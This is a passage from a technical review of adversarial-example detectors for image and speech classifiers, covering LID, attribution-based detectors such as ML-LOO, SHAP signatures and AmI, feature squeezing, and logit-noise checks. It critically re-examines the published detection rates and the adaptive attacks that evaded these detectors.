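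Some attacks altered only the image, with an L∞ budget of 8/255, and others also replaced a word in the text. Against static attacks on a CLIP model that classified ImageNet photographs, LID had AUCs of 0.993 and 0.995, slightly below the plain average distance, which had 0.997 for both. LID was more useful on ALBEF when the attack targeted the joint representation, with an AUC of 0.79 compared with 0.52 for the average distance, though the Mahalanobis distance reached 0.81. For CLIP, the LID estimate used 100 neighbours from a batch of 128, so it is hardly local and describes the spread of distances to most of the batch.

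Unlike most of the work in this line, the study includes adaptive attacks. The attacker adds the detector's own score to the objective, but has to compute it with a different batch of legitimate images from the one the detector uses. The AUCs for the image-only attack, on a task that matches photographs with captions, were:

| Model and dataset | LID, static | LID, adaptive | Average distance, static | Average distance, adaptive |
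|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ResNet-50), Flickr30k | 0.98 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| CLIP (ViT-B/16), Flickr30k | 0.99 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| CLIP (ViT-B/16), COCO | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| ALBEF, Flickr30k | 0.95 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| TCL, Flickr30k | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.96 | 0.51 |

The table does not support Hasanebrahimi and colleagues' conclusion that the detector remains robust. An AUC of 0.32 means that the adversarial image looked more normal than the legitimate one in about two out of three pairs, and the average distance is nearly useless on ALBEF and TCL.

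The higher values for LID may also overstate how well it detects attacks. In the attacks on the joint representation of ALBEF, the AUC on Flickr30k rose from 0.74 to 0.90 when the attacker tried to lower the LID. A competent attack should not raise the AUC, because the attacker could always use the static attack instead. Part of the rise may come from a change in batch size between the two tests, but it also looks a lot like the stuck optimisation of 2018. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues ran a second kind of adaptive attack, which alternates between fooling the model and lowering the score, and report that the detector withstood it.

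### Speech

In *Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models*, Arcos-Holzinger, Erfani and colleagues (2026) measure LID in WavLM and wav2vec 2.0, two networks that learn from unlabelled recordings and serve as a basis for speech recognition. A recording yields short frames, each with its own activations. The researchers estimate the LID of each frame and average over the recording, which gives one value for each of the 12 layers. They then fit a logistic regression, as in 2018. Sarah Erfani and James Bailey worked on this study, on GeoDetect and on the 2018 detector, so the three are not fully independent.

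The attacks were two forms of PGD. One distorts the network's final representation as much as possible, and the other is designed to make the transcription wrong. Neither is targeted or adaptive. The legitimate class consisted of recordings with ordinary interference from random noise, crowd babble or a second speaker. Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues matched the level of this interference to that of the attack, with the signal's amplitude 1 to 100 times that of the disturbance.

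Distinguishing adversarial inputs from noisy ones is harder and more realistic than distinguishing them from clean ones, and it shows that a high LID alone is not a sign of an attack. In wav2vec 2.0, babble as loud as the speech raised the average LID by 7.5, while the attack on the transcription raised it by 6.2. The pattern across layers distinguished the attacks from noise. As the disturbance got weaker, the LID of ordinary noisy speech returned to normal, but that of adversarial speech tended to stay high in the early layers. In the image classifiers of Ma and colleagues, the signal was in the last layers, so anyone building such a detector has to find the useful layers again for each kind of model.

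The AUC was 1.00 for the loudest disturbances and fell to between 0.78 and 0.98 for the faintest. The faintest attacks rarely spoiled the transcription, so missing them does little harm. The middle of the range is more relevant. When the speech was ten times as strong as the disturbance, the attack on WavLM's transcription succeeded on 28% of the recordings. The AUC there was 0.97, but catching 95% of the adversarial recordings meant flagging 20% of the ordinary noisy ones.

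## Reading the explanation of a prediction

An explanation here is usually a list of attributions, one score for each input feature or neuron. A detector can compute these scores for every input and flag any input whose scores look unusual. Researchers have tried measuring the spread of the scores, training a network on their pattern, and checking whether a prediction depends on things a person would recognise, such as a nose.

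### Three ways to compute an attribution

Leave-one-out masks one feature at a time and records how far the probability of the predicted class $c$ drops:

$$\phi_i = f(x)_c - f(x_{(i)})_c,$$

where $x_{(i)}$ is the input with feature $i$ replaced by a reference value, such as 0. If masking a pixel value lowers the probability of "cat" from 0.90 to 0.87, the score is 0.03. A negative score means that masking raises the probability. The method takes one pass through the network per feature and one for the unmasked input. That makes 3,073 passes for a CIFAR-10 image and about 150,000 for a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels.

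Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players. Start with every feature at its reference value and switch the features to their actual values in a random order. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output when its turn comes:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

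where $N$ is the set of all $d$ features and $v(S)$ is the output when only the features in $S$ have their actual values. The exact calculation needs $v$ for all $2^d$ subsets, which is over a million for 20 features. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, consider it generally infeasible beyond that number. SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) is a family of methods that approximate these values. KernelSHAP estimates them from a sample of masked inputs. DeepSHAP passes contributions back through the network layer by layer, which is much faster but only a rule of thumb for most deep networks.

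The method that requires the least computation is the gradient, the slope of the class output with respect to each feature. One forward and one backward pass give the scores for all features, but these scores describe only the effect of very small changes to the input. Integrated gradients covers larger changes by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a reference input to the actual one and multiplying the average by the difference between the two inputs. This requires one backward pass for each point on the line.

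The methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. Take two features that both equal 1, with a reference value of 0:

| Method | Output needs both: $x_1x_2$ | Either is enough: $x_1+x_2-x_1x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Gradient | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Shapley value | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |

Leave-one-out gives no credit to a feature that another can replace, and neighbouring pixels in a photograph can often replace each other. The explanation also depends on the reference. If the reference is (1, 0) instead of (0, 0), the Shapley values in the first column become 0 and 1. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A detector built on one method will therefore need new thresholds, and perhaps a new design, if another method replaces it.

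### A threshold on the spread

Yang and colleagues use the interquartile range (IQR) of the leave-one-out scores, the 75th percentile minus the 25th, to detect the wider spread on adversarial images.

Suppose an image has only eight features, with these scores before and after an attack, in ascending order:

| | Scores | 2nd | 6th | IQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0, 0, .01, .01, .01, .02, .02, .03 | 0 | .02 | .02 |
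| After | −.30, −.10, −.05, .05, .10, .20, .35, .50 | −.10 | .20 | .30 |

With eight scores, the 25th percentile is the second lowest and the 75th is the sixth lowest. A detector with a threshold of 0.1 would pass the first image and flag the second. The IQR excludes the extremes, so a few very important pixels do not raise it. The standard deviation and the median absolute deviation worked nearly as well.

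Yang and colleagues conjecture that attacks push images into an unstable region of the decision surface. But part of the effect follows from the softmax function alone. With two classes, a small change in the gap between the logits changes the probability $p$ by about $p(1-p)$ times as much. If masking a pixel shifts the gap by 0.1, the probability moves by 0.025 at $p = 0.5$ but by only 0.001 at $p = 0.99$. The scores of a borderline image are therefore about 25 times larger than those of a confidently classified one, even if masking shifts the logit gap equally in both. On this account, the IQR mostly measures how close the input is to the boundary, which would explain why Yang and colleagues found it weak against high-confidence adversarial examples.

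Their remedy, ML-LOO (for multi-layer leave-one-out), looks at neurons inside the network as well as at its output. For a neuron $n$ with activation $f_n$, the score of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_{f_n}(x)_i = f_n(x) - f_n(x_{(i)}).$$

The masked inputs have to go through the network anyway, so these scores require no further passes. ML-LOO computes one IQR per neuron and combines them with a logistic regression. The idea is that a high-confidence adversarial example starts out nearly identical to the original image and ends up deep inside the wrong class. Its representation has to move from one class to the other over the layers, so some neurons in the middle should still show uncertainty between the two. However, the logistic regression needs adversarial examples to train on, whereas legitimate images are enough to set a threshold on a single IQR.

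### How ML-LOO compares with LID and Mahalanobis distance

For each attack, Yang and colleagues trained the detectors on 1,000 adversarial images and their originals and tested them on another 1,000 pairs. These are the detection rates at a 1% false positive rate for a residual network on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | LID | Mahalanobis distance | ML-LOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CW | 55% | 57% | 86% |
| PGD | 52% | 41% | 96% |
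| FGSM | 29% | 4% | 82% |
| DeepFool | 57% | 60% | 89% |
| Boundary attack | 64% | 60% | 92% |
| JSMA | 49% | 45% | 46% |

The boundary attack needs only the classifier's decisions, so ML-LOO's advantage isn't limited to attacks that use gradients. But all the attacks were static, and the advantage depends on the classifier. On a different network, a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, ML-LOO had an AUC of 0.958 against CW but caught only 7% of the adversarial examples at a 1% false positive rate. LID also caught 7%, and the Mahalanobis detector caught none.

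On MNIST, ML-LOO had an AUC of 1.000 against every attack, but this may be partly because most of a digit image is black. If black has the value 0 and the reference is also 0, masking a black pixel changes nothing, so most scores on a clean digit are exactly zero. An attack that turns the background slightly grey makes many of them non-zero. A check for pixels that are nearly but not quite black could detect the same attacks without using the network.

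Yang and colleagues also trained the detectors on CW examples with $\kappa$ drawn at random from the odd numbers between 1 and 29, then tested them at other confidence levels:

| Test examples | AUC, LID | AUC, Mahalanobis | AUC, ML-LOO | ML-LOO detection rate at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\kappa = 0$ | 0.445 | 0.641 | 0.711 | 21% |
| Mixed, as in training | 0.649 | 0.640 | 0.840 | 42% |
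| $\kappa = 50$ | 0.816 | 0.966 | 0.988 | 94% |

ML-LOO is clearly the best of the three, and it catches very confident examples, perhaps in part because they need larger changes to the pixels. But it misses 58% of the mixed examples, so it has not solved the problem. Training on mixed examples also made it worse at detecting borderline ones. When Yang and colleagues trained ML-LOO on the standard CW attack, it caught 98% of those examples at a 5% false positive rate, compared with 21% when it was trained on mixed examples. Lu and colleagues found the same trade-off with LID.

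Results vary just as much on attacks that the detector was not trained on. After training on CW, ML-LOO had AUCs of at least 0.98 against DeepFool, JSMA and the boundary attack, all of which look for small changes to the input. Its AUC was 0.879 against PGD and 0.796 against FGSM. At a 5% false positive rate, it detected 14% of the FGSM examples, fewer than LID (17%) or the Mahalanobis detector (22%).

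### SHAP values as a signature

Fidel and colleagues use DeepExplainer, an implementation of DeepSHAP, to compute SHAP values for the neurons in the classifier's penultimate layer. They then let a second network learn which patterns are suspicious, rather than choosing a statistic such as the IQR in advance. Their CIFAR-10 classifier has 64 neurons in that layer and ten classes, so each image gets a signature of 640 numbers, one for each neuron's contribution to each class. Using 64 neurons instead of 3,072 pixel values reduces the computation. This detector is a small network with three hidden layers, trained on the signatures of 19,463 normal and 10,134 adversarial images.

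The detector's AUC was 0.966 on CIFAR-10 and 0.967 on MNIST. To simulate an unknown attack, Fidel and colleagues left one combination of attack and distance measure out of the training data and tested the detector on it, repeating this for each combination. The AUCs hardly changed, at 0.965 and 0.973. They conclude that the signature captures an intrinsic property of adversarial examples.

The test does not support so strong a conclusion, because removing one combination leaves similar ones in the training set. For example, the detector can still learn from BIM when PGD is missing, or from the L2 version of an attack when the L∞ version is missing. ML-LOO faced a harder test because it was trained only on CW.

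It is also unclear how much the explanation contributes. Each logit is a weighted sum of the penultimate layer's activations, so the Shapley value of neuron $i$ for class $j$ is $w_{ij}(h_i - \bar h_i)$, where $h_i$ is the neuron's activation, $\bar h_i$ its average over the reference inputs and $w_{ij}$ the weight. If SHAP explains the logits, the 640 numbers are the 64 activations, shifted and rescaled in ten ways. This may make them easier to learn from, but a network trained directly on the activations might do as well. Fidel and colleagues did not run that comparison.

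They also did not test an adaptive attack, which they leave to future work. They note that such an attack would not be trivial because the SHAP computation is not differentiable. An attacker could still replace it with a differentiable approximation, or build high-confidence adversarial examples and keep those that pass the detector.

### Attacks Meet Interpretability

*Attacks Meet Interpretability* (Tao, Ma and colleagues, 2018) starts from the intuition that a face recogniser should identify a person by the eyes, nose and mouth. If it identifies an altered photograph of one actor as another, those features can't be the reason, because they have hardly changed. The paper's detector, AmI, works on the face recognition network VGG-Face and has three stages.

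1. **Find the neurons tied to each facial feature.** Replace the nose in a photograph with other people's noses, and keep the neurons that change by more than the median for their layer. Then paste the original nose onto other faces, and keep the neurons that change by no more than the median. Neurons that meet both conditions are "witnesses" for the nose. Ten photographs are enough, and a layer of several hundred neurons yields fewer than 20 witnesses per feature.
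2. **Build a second network.** Copy the original, strengthen the witnesses and weaken other neurons whose activations exceed the witnesses' average.
3. **Compare.** Run the input through both networks and flag it if they name different people.

The strengthening step turns out to matter most for what followed. It multiplies a witness's activation $v$ by

$$1.15 + \Big(1 - e^{-(v - \min)/(\beta\sigma)}\Big),$$

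where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the witnesses' activations and $\min$ their minimum. Tao and colleagues give $\beta$ as 60. An activation two standard deviations above the minimum then grows by 18%. With $\beta = 5$ it would grow by 48%, so a small $\beta$ makes the second network much less like the first.

Tao and colleagues tested seven kinds of attack with 100 adversarial images for each setting. AmI caught 94% on average, with a false positive rate of 9.91%. Feature squeezing, Xu and colleagues' method, caught 55% with a false positive rate of 23.32%.

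A few months later, Carlini (2019) showed in *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* that AmI is not robust. He picked a wrong identity at random and built a high-confidence adversarial example against the original network only. If the second network's prediction differed, he discarded the image and tried another identity. He always succeeded eventually, within an L∞ distance of 0.01, or about two and a half brightness steps. AmI therefore detected 0% of his final images, although it flags 9.9% of legitimate photographs.

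The 0% detection rate covers only images that Carlini had selected because they evaded the detector. The median number of attempts was 25. If every attempt had the same chance of evading AmI, that chance was about 3%, so AmI flagged most of the images he made. Ma, Ye and Mehnaz (2023), in *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings*, criticise him for counting only the misses. However, an attacker with a copy of both networks can discard the failures in private and submit only the image that works. Carlini also expected an attack aimed at the detector to be much more efficient.

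### Tuning the detector to the attack

Ma and Ye (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, went back to the original code and data, and could not reproduce the published figures with $\beta = 60$. They could reproduce them exactly by choosing a different $\beta$ for each attack:

| Attack | Published detection rate | With $\beta = 60$ | $\beta$ that restores the published rate |
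|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, first label as target | 97% | 19% | 8 |
| Patch, next label as target | 98% | 40% | 8 |
| Glasses, first label as target | 85% | 36% | 19 |
| Glasses, next label as target | 85% | 44% | 16.5 |
| FGSM | 91% | 66% | 12 |
| BIM | 90% | 61% | 14 |

The patch and glasses attacks add a visible patch or a pair of printed glasses to the face. The targets are the first identity in the network's list and the one that follows the correct identity.

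Ma and Ye infer that the original results came from tuning $\beta$. That may be so, but tuning would not explain why Tao and colleagues also reported catching 94% and 97% of the patch examples without any strengthening, where $\beta$ plays no part. The released code may therefore differ from the original experiment in other ways. Either way, an operator cannot use a setting that depends on knowing the attack in advance.

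Ma and Ye also generated 6,705 images with Carlini's code and ran AmI on them. With $\beta = 60$ it missed three adversarial examples. With $\beta = 5$ it caught all three, and they describe this as a 100% detection rate under Carlini's conditions. Their full counts are less flattering:

| Original network | Second network | AmI's decision | $\beta = 60$ | $\beta = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Same answer | Pass | 4,241 | 437 |
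| Correct | Different answer | Flag | 10 | 4,948 |
| Wrong | Different answer | Flag | 10 | 1,320 |
| Wrong | Same answer | Pass | 3 | 0 |
| Total | | | 4,264 | 6,705 |

At $\beta = 5$, AmI flagged 4,948 (92%) of the 5,385 images that the original network had classified correctly. This is not quite a false positive rate, because these images were failed attacks rather than untouched photographs. But the second network now classified 93% of all images differently from the first, which suggests that the strengthening had broken it. Flagging 92% of images at random would have had a 78% chance of catching all three missed examples.

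The run with $\beta = 60$ is also weak evidence, because it covers only 4,264 images, of which 13 fooled the original network. Ma and Ye also found that AmI's decisions on a few examples varied with the operating system and the software framework. They suggest that the two versions of VGG-Face differ in accuracy. A fair comparison would fix $\beta$ in advance and report detection and false positive rates together at that setting, which neither of these re-examinations did.

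### Changing the explanation without changing the prediction

Apart from AmI's own problems, any detector that relies on attributions has the more general problem that attributions can be manipulated. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) showed this in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*. They made changes to photographs that were hard to see and kept the network's output about the same, but turned the explanation into almost anything they chose. In one case, the attribution map showed the words "this explanation was manipulated".

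A two-feature example shows how a small change in the input can completely change a gradient-based explanation without changing the prediction. A small network of ReLU neurons, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, can compute $\max(x_1, x_2)$. Its output is 1.00 at both (1.00, 0.99) and (0.99, 1.00), but the gradient is (1, 0) at the first point and (0, 1) at the second, so all the credit moves from the first feature to the second. The output of a ReLU network forms a surface of many flat pieces joined at edges, and a small step across an edge can change the slope completely while barely changing the height.

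An attacker who wants to get past a detector has to change the prediction while keeping the explanation normal. *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (2018) demonstrates an attack that picks a wrong class and a target attribution map at random, then searches for one altered image that produces both. According to the paper, the attack succeeds because the attributions describe only part of what the classifier does, which leaves room to control the prediction and the attribution map at once. Fooling ML-LOO may be easier in one respect, since the attacker has to reduce the spread of the attribution scores but does not have to reproduce a particular map.

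*eXIAA* (2025) presents a one-step attack that changes the explanations of a model's predictions without access to the model's weights or design. The attack uses the explanation of an image from a competing class.

### Does the fragility belong to the model?

Yang and colleagues argue that the attribution method only reflects the sensitivity of the underlying model. They cite earlier findings that gradient-based explanations of adversarially trained networks are less sensitive to small changes, and a similar theoretical result for logistic regression.

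The two-feature example supports them. Softplus is a version of the ReLU with its sharp edge rounded off. With softplus in place of the ReLU and a moderate degree of rounding, the gradient is about (0.52, 0.48) at (1.00, 0.99) and about (0.48, 0.52) at (0.99, 1.00), so the explanation hardly changes between the two points. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) combines softplus with weight decay, which keeps the weights small, and a penalty on the network's curvature. In a network trained with all three, the explanation stayed approximately constant under manipulation.

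Adversarial training also makes attribution maps cleaner, and Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) offer a reason in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*. An attacker with an L∞ budget of $\varepsilon$ can change the output of a linear classifier with weights $w$ by at most $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. Training against that attacker therefore penalises the sum of the absolute weights, which tends to drive many weights to exactly zero. The gradient of a linear classifier is $w$, so most features end up with an attribution of zero. Lunk and colleagues prove a related result for networks with a single hidden layer, in the limit where the training data and the number of neurons grow and the attack budget shrinks to zero. In their experiments, adversarial training made the gradients smaller and sparser.

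This is a good defence of attributions, but a weaker one for detectors that use them. ML-LOO works because an attack disturbs the attribution scores. A smoother model makes the scores less fragile by reducing that disturbance, but it may also remove part of the signal the detector uses. Testing the detectors on adversarially trained classifiers would show whether it does, but Yang et al. and Fidel et al. used ordinary ones.

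*Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) points out that even a very stable attribution map can highlight a misleading region of the image. A detector that checks whether a prediction is based on the right features, as AmI does, therefore can't rely on stability alone.

### Detectors from 2024 to 2026

In *PASA*, Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues (2024) object that ML-LOO takes a lot of computation and needs a separate detector for each attack. Their detector adds random noise to the input and measures how far the logits and the integrated gradients move. It needs only two predictions and two attributions per input, and only legitimate inputs to set both thresholds.

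Surprisingly, Bhusal and colleagues found that noise affected legitimate images more than adversarial ones on CIFAR-10, whereas they expect the opposite on MNIST. They attribute this to legitimate images in complex datasets lying near a decision boundary, while adversarial ones already lie outside the region of the training data, where more noise makes less difference. Anyone who builds such a detector therefore has to check which side of the threshold indicates an adversarial image. On average, their detector's AUC was 14% higher than that of four other detectors, including ML-LOO, on CIFAR-10 and 35% higher on ImageNet. They also report that it remained competitive under adaptive attacks on both the prediction and the attribution.

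Another way to avoid training on attacks is to learn what normal explanations look like. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting* (2025) does this for network traffic from connected devices. It computes SHAP values for each record and uses those from clean traffic to train an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct its input. An explanation unlike any in the training data should be hard to reconstruct. The experiments compare this model with an autoencoder hardened by adversarial training, a more demanding baseline than an undefended model.

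Two other studies look at vision transformers, networks that split an image into patches and learn how much the processing of each patch should depend on the others. In one example from *Protego* (2025), an attack moved the attributions for a picture of an eagle from the head and beak to the edges of the image. Protego's detector had higher AUCs than feature squeezing and LID on standard attacks such as PGD and CW, reaching 1.00 in some cases.

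Su and Luo (2026), in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, use signed attributions. They divide the total score of the patches that support the predicted class by the total size of the scores that count against it. If the patches score 3, 1 and −2, the ratio is 4/2 = 2. Attacks tended to raise the ratio on photographs with several objects. The AUC was 0.781 for PGD, 0.842 for CW and 0.764 for MI-FGSM, which adds momentum to BIM's steps.

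These figures are modest, and a more serious problem is that a defender cannot compute the score. Su and Luo define it as the ratio for the attacked image minus the ratio for the clean one, but a defender has only the incoming image. A usable detector would have to threshold the ratio itself, and would probably do worse because the ratio also varies between photographs for harmless reasons. Su and Luo acknowledge that they did not compare the method with dedicated detectors or test it against adaptive attacks.

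Detectors that use internal neurons also have to be retrained when the operator replaces the classifier. The 64 neurons behind a SHAP signature have no counterparts in a new network, so the detector has to learn again from new adversarial examples. *GraphRectify* reduces this retraining for a detector based on activations by keeping the part that compares layers with one another and training only an adapter for the new classifier. Across three datasets and three changes of network, this gave a higher overall AUC than training a new detector from scratch, although training from scratch remained competitive when very little data was available. None of the tested detectors used attributions.

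## Checking whether the prediction survives a harmless change

A consistency check runs the classifier on an input and on a copy with a change that should not affect the prediction, such as a slight blur. If the two predictions differ by more than a set threshold, the check flags the input. The simplest version needs only the classifier's outputs and some legitimate inputs for setting the threshold, so an operator can add it to almost any model.

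### Three ways to squeeze an image

Xu and colleagues built feature squeezing, the best-known detector of this type, on the idea that image files record far more detail than a classifier needs. The extra detail gives an attacker more ways to alter an image. A squeezer removes some of this detail by turning many slightly different images into the same image.

Bit-depth reduction leaves fewer brightness levels. To reduce a pixel value between 0 and 1 to $i$ bits, it multiplies the value by $2^i - 1$, rounds the result to a whole number and divides by $2^i - 1$. One bit leaves only black and white, which suits MNIST because most of its pixels are already close to one or the other. If an attack raises a black pixel from 0 to 0.3, rounding to one bit returns it to 0.

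For photographs, by contrast, the squeezer keeps four bits, which leaves 16 levels spaced 17 steps apart on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. Suppose an attack shifts every pixel by 3 steps and the original values cover the scale evenly. About 3 in 17 pixels then cross a rounding boundary and jump by 17 steps, so the average shift is still 3 and the attack is not erased. But rounding also moves each pixel by up to 8 steps in a direction unrelated to the attack, which has much the same effect as adding noise.

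Median smoothing replaces each pixel with the median of a small window. For a 2 × 2 window, Xu and colleagues take the larger of the two middle values. If the values are 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 and an attack changes the 0.2 to 1.0, the median rises from 0.3 to 0.4, while the mean rises from 0.3 to 0.5. Median smoothing therefore removes almost all of the effect of an isolated extreme pixel, but extreme values can remain when two such pixels fall in the same window.

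Non-local means averages patches from elsewhere in the image that resemble the patch around a pixel. Random deviations tend to cancel out, while edges stay sharp.

The table shows how often a CIFAR-10 classifier gave the correct label after each squeezer was applied. Each attack was tested on 100 images, and the CW attacks targeted the class after the correct one in the list of classes.

| Squeezer | Legitimate | FGSM | CW (L∞) | CW (L2) | CW (L0) |
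|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | 15% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 bits | 93.1% | 21% | 69% | 84% | 7% |
| Median, 2 × 2 | 89.3% | 38% | 84% | 87% | 88% |
| Non-local means | 91.2% | 27% | 80% | 84% | 11% |

The L0 attack makes large changes to about 2% of the pixels. Rounding doesn't remove changes that large, and non-local means hardly helps, but median smoothing restores the correct label on 88% of the images. It also does the most damage to legitimate images, probably because even a tiny window blurs a picture only 32 pixels wide.

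### From two predictions to a score

An operator could simply use the prediction on the squeezed image, but that would open a new weakness. An attacker could make an image that looks uniformly grey out of pixels with values of 0.49 and 0.51, and a one-bit squeezer would turn it into any black-and-white picture the attacker liked. Feature squeezing therefore compares the two predictions. Let $g(x)$ be the list of softmax probabilities for an input $x$, and $x_k$ the copy from squeezer $k$. The consistency score is

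$$s(x) = \max_k \, \lVert g(x) - g(x_k) \rVert_1,$$

where the L1 distance adds up the absolute differences between the two lists. It runs from 0, for identical predictions, to 2, when each prediction is certain of a different class.

Xu and colleagues set the threshold so that at most 5% of the legitimate images in the detector's training half exceed it, which gives 1.1402 on CIFAR-10. Here are three examples with three classes:

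| Original prediction | After squeezing | Score | Does the label change? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .90, .05, .05 | .10, .85, .05 | 1.6 | Yes | Flag |
| .55, .45, 0 | .35, .65, 0 | 0.4 | Yes | Pass |
| 1, 0, 0 | .40, .30, .30 | 1.2 | No | Flag |

The score is twice the amount of probability that moves between classes, so more than 57% of the probability has to move for the score to exceed this threshold. A change of label is neither necessary nor sufficient for this.

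The detector takes the maximum over squeezers because an operator doesn't know which attack to expect. However, the maximum also selects the most destructive squeezer on legitimate images. On CIFAR-10, the detector combines 5-bit reduction, median smoothing and non-local means. Used alone, these would need thresholds of 0.33, 1.13 and 0.29. The joint threshold of 1.14 is close to median smoothing's and far too high for the two gentler squeezers to contribute much. Median smoothing alone caught 83.6% of the adversarial examples, and all three together caught 84.5%. Xu and colleagues expect separate thresholds to work better.

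### Which static attacks get through

Against static attacks, the best combinations of squeezers caught 98.2% of successful adversarial examples on MNIST (with a 4.0% false positive rate), 84.5% on CIFAR-10 (4.9%) and 85.9% on ImageNet (8.3%). At a stricter false positive rate of 1.28%, the detection rate on CIFAR-10 fell to 62%.

The averages hide large differences between attacks:

| Attack | Average L2 change, CIFAR-10 | Detection rate, CIFAR-10 | Detection rate, ImageNet |
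|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.86 | 20.8% | 43.4% |
| BIM | 0.37 | 55.0% | 64.4% |
| DeepFool | 0.24 | 77.4% | 78.6% |
| CW (L∞) | 0.45 | 98.1% | 97.9% |
| CW (L2) | 0.29 | 100% | 91.5% |
| CW (L0) | 2.10 | 98.1% | 98.2% |

Oddly, the two simplest attacks, FGSM and BIM, do best. Xu and colleagues suspect this is because these attacks make larger changes, which survive the squeezing. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples*, similarly argue that squeezing easily removes the CW attacks partly because those attacks change the image as little as possible.

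This explanation fits FGSM but not BIM. On CIFAR-10, BIM made smaller changes than the L∞ version of CW, and the classifier was about equally confident in both cases (95% and 98%), yet the detector caught 55% of the BIM images and 98% of the CW images. FGSM, BIM and DeepFool are also untargeted, and they have the three lowest detection rates on both datasets. This may be because an untargeted attack ends up in whichever wrong class is easiest to reach. If it turns a cat into a dog, a blurred copy may still look more like a dog to the classifier, whereas if a targeted attack turns the cat into a ship, little else in the picture supports that label. None of these studies tested this guess, and each detection rate rests on only about 50 images. If it is right, the overall detection rate of 84.5% is inflated, because eight of the eleven attacks behind it were targeted.

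The detector also flagged 22% of the failed adversarial examples on CIFAR-10. If images were flagged independently, ten failed attempts would set off at least one alarm 92% of the time, but ten images from a legitimate user would do so 40% of the time. An operator who wants to block attackers therefore needs to count alarms instead of reacting to the first one.

Feature squeezing works less well on a poor classifier. In their note on the CW attacks, Xu and colleagues used median smoothing with a CIFAR-10 network that classified only 78.3% of legitimate images correctly. The detector caught 95% of the adversarial examples but also flagged 20% of the legitimate images. They think this is because a poor classifier's predictions are unstable even on legitimate images.

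### The exchange over adaptive attacks

Warren He and colleagues published an adaptive attack on feature squeezing in 2017. It adds a penalty to the CW objective for the L1 distance between the model's predictions before and after squeezing, which favors wrong answers that survive squeezing. Rounding, one of the squeezers, has no useful gradient, so the attack restarts from several random points to improve the chance that one result survives rounding too. On MNIST, it succeeded every time against an early version of feature squeezing with a detection threshold of 0.3076.

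Xu and colleagues then ran the attack against their final MNIST detector, whose threshold is 0.0029. They used 100 digits and three goals: any wrong class, the next class in the list, and the class with the lowest predicted probability.

| Test | Any wrong class | Next class | Least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed squeezers, no limit on the change | 68% | 44% | 24% |
| Fixed squeezers, L∞ change of at most 0.3 | 1% | 0% | 0% |
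| Randomised squeezer, attacker unprepared | 17% | 16% | 8% |
| Randomised squeezer, attacker prepared | 46.5% | 34.5% | 28.5% |

The attack succeeded 68% of the time, so an attacker can fool the classifier and the detector at once. But the attack could change any pixel by any amount, and many of the images were unrecognisable or obviously suspicious, so we can't conclude that they are adversarial examples in the usual sense. The 32% of failures are also only weak evidence for the detector, because an attack with no limit on the change fails only when its search gets stuck, as in the adaptive test of the LID detector.

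Xu and colleagues consider 1% the more realistic figure, since 0.3 is a common budget on MNIST. But they got the 1% figure by clipping the changes made by a search that minimises L2 distance. A search that kept to the L∞ limit from the start would spread the change over more pixels and might succeed more often. MNIST is also the dataset where one-bit rounding works best. Xu and colleagues did not run the attack on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, because they had no version of non-local means that the attack could use. He and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 detector that used the other two squeezers, and got results similar to those on MNIST.

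The lower half of the table gives results for a countermeasure in which the one-bit squeezer draws its cutoff from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.0625, instead of always rounding at 0.5. The attack's success rate drops from 68% to 17%, but only if the attacker still assumes a cutoff of 0.5. Optimising against cutoffs of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 together raises the rate to 46.5%. The randomness didn't help when the target was the least likely class, where the prepared attacker did slightly better against the randomised detector (28.5%) than the original attacker did against the fixed one (24%). It did force larger changes, with the average L2 distance for the untargeted attack rising from 2.80 to 3.63. An attacker could also use more than three cutoffs to approximate the normal distribution more closely.

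### Adding noise and reading the logits

Adding random noise is an even simpler change than squeezing. A confident prediction may keep its label even when the noise changes its logits substantially, so checking only the label can miss the change. If noise cuts the top logit's lead over the next from 20 to 12, for example, the top probability stays above 0.9999.

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, therefore look at the logits directly. Let $y$ be the predicted class, $z$ another class and $f$ the logits. For random noise $\eta$, they measure how far $z$ catches up with $y$:

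$$g_{y,z}(x, \eta) = \big[f_z(x+\eta) - f_y(x+\eta)\big] - \big[f_z(x) - f_y(x)\big].$$

They average this over many draws of noise, subtract the mean for legitimate images of class $y$ and divide by the standard deviation. The detector flags the input if the result passes a threshold for any class $z$. Each ordered pair of classes has its own mean, standard deviation and threshold, because some classes are easier to confuse than others. CIFAR-10 has 90 such pairs and ImageNet has 999,000.

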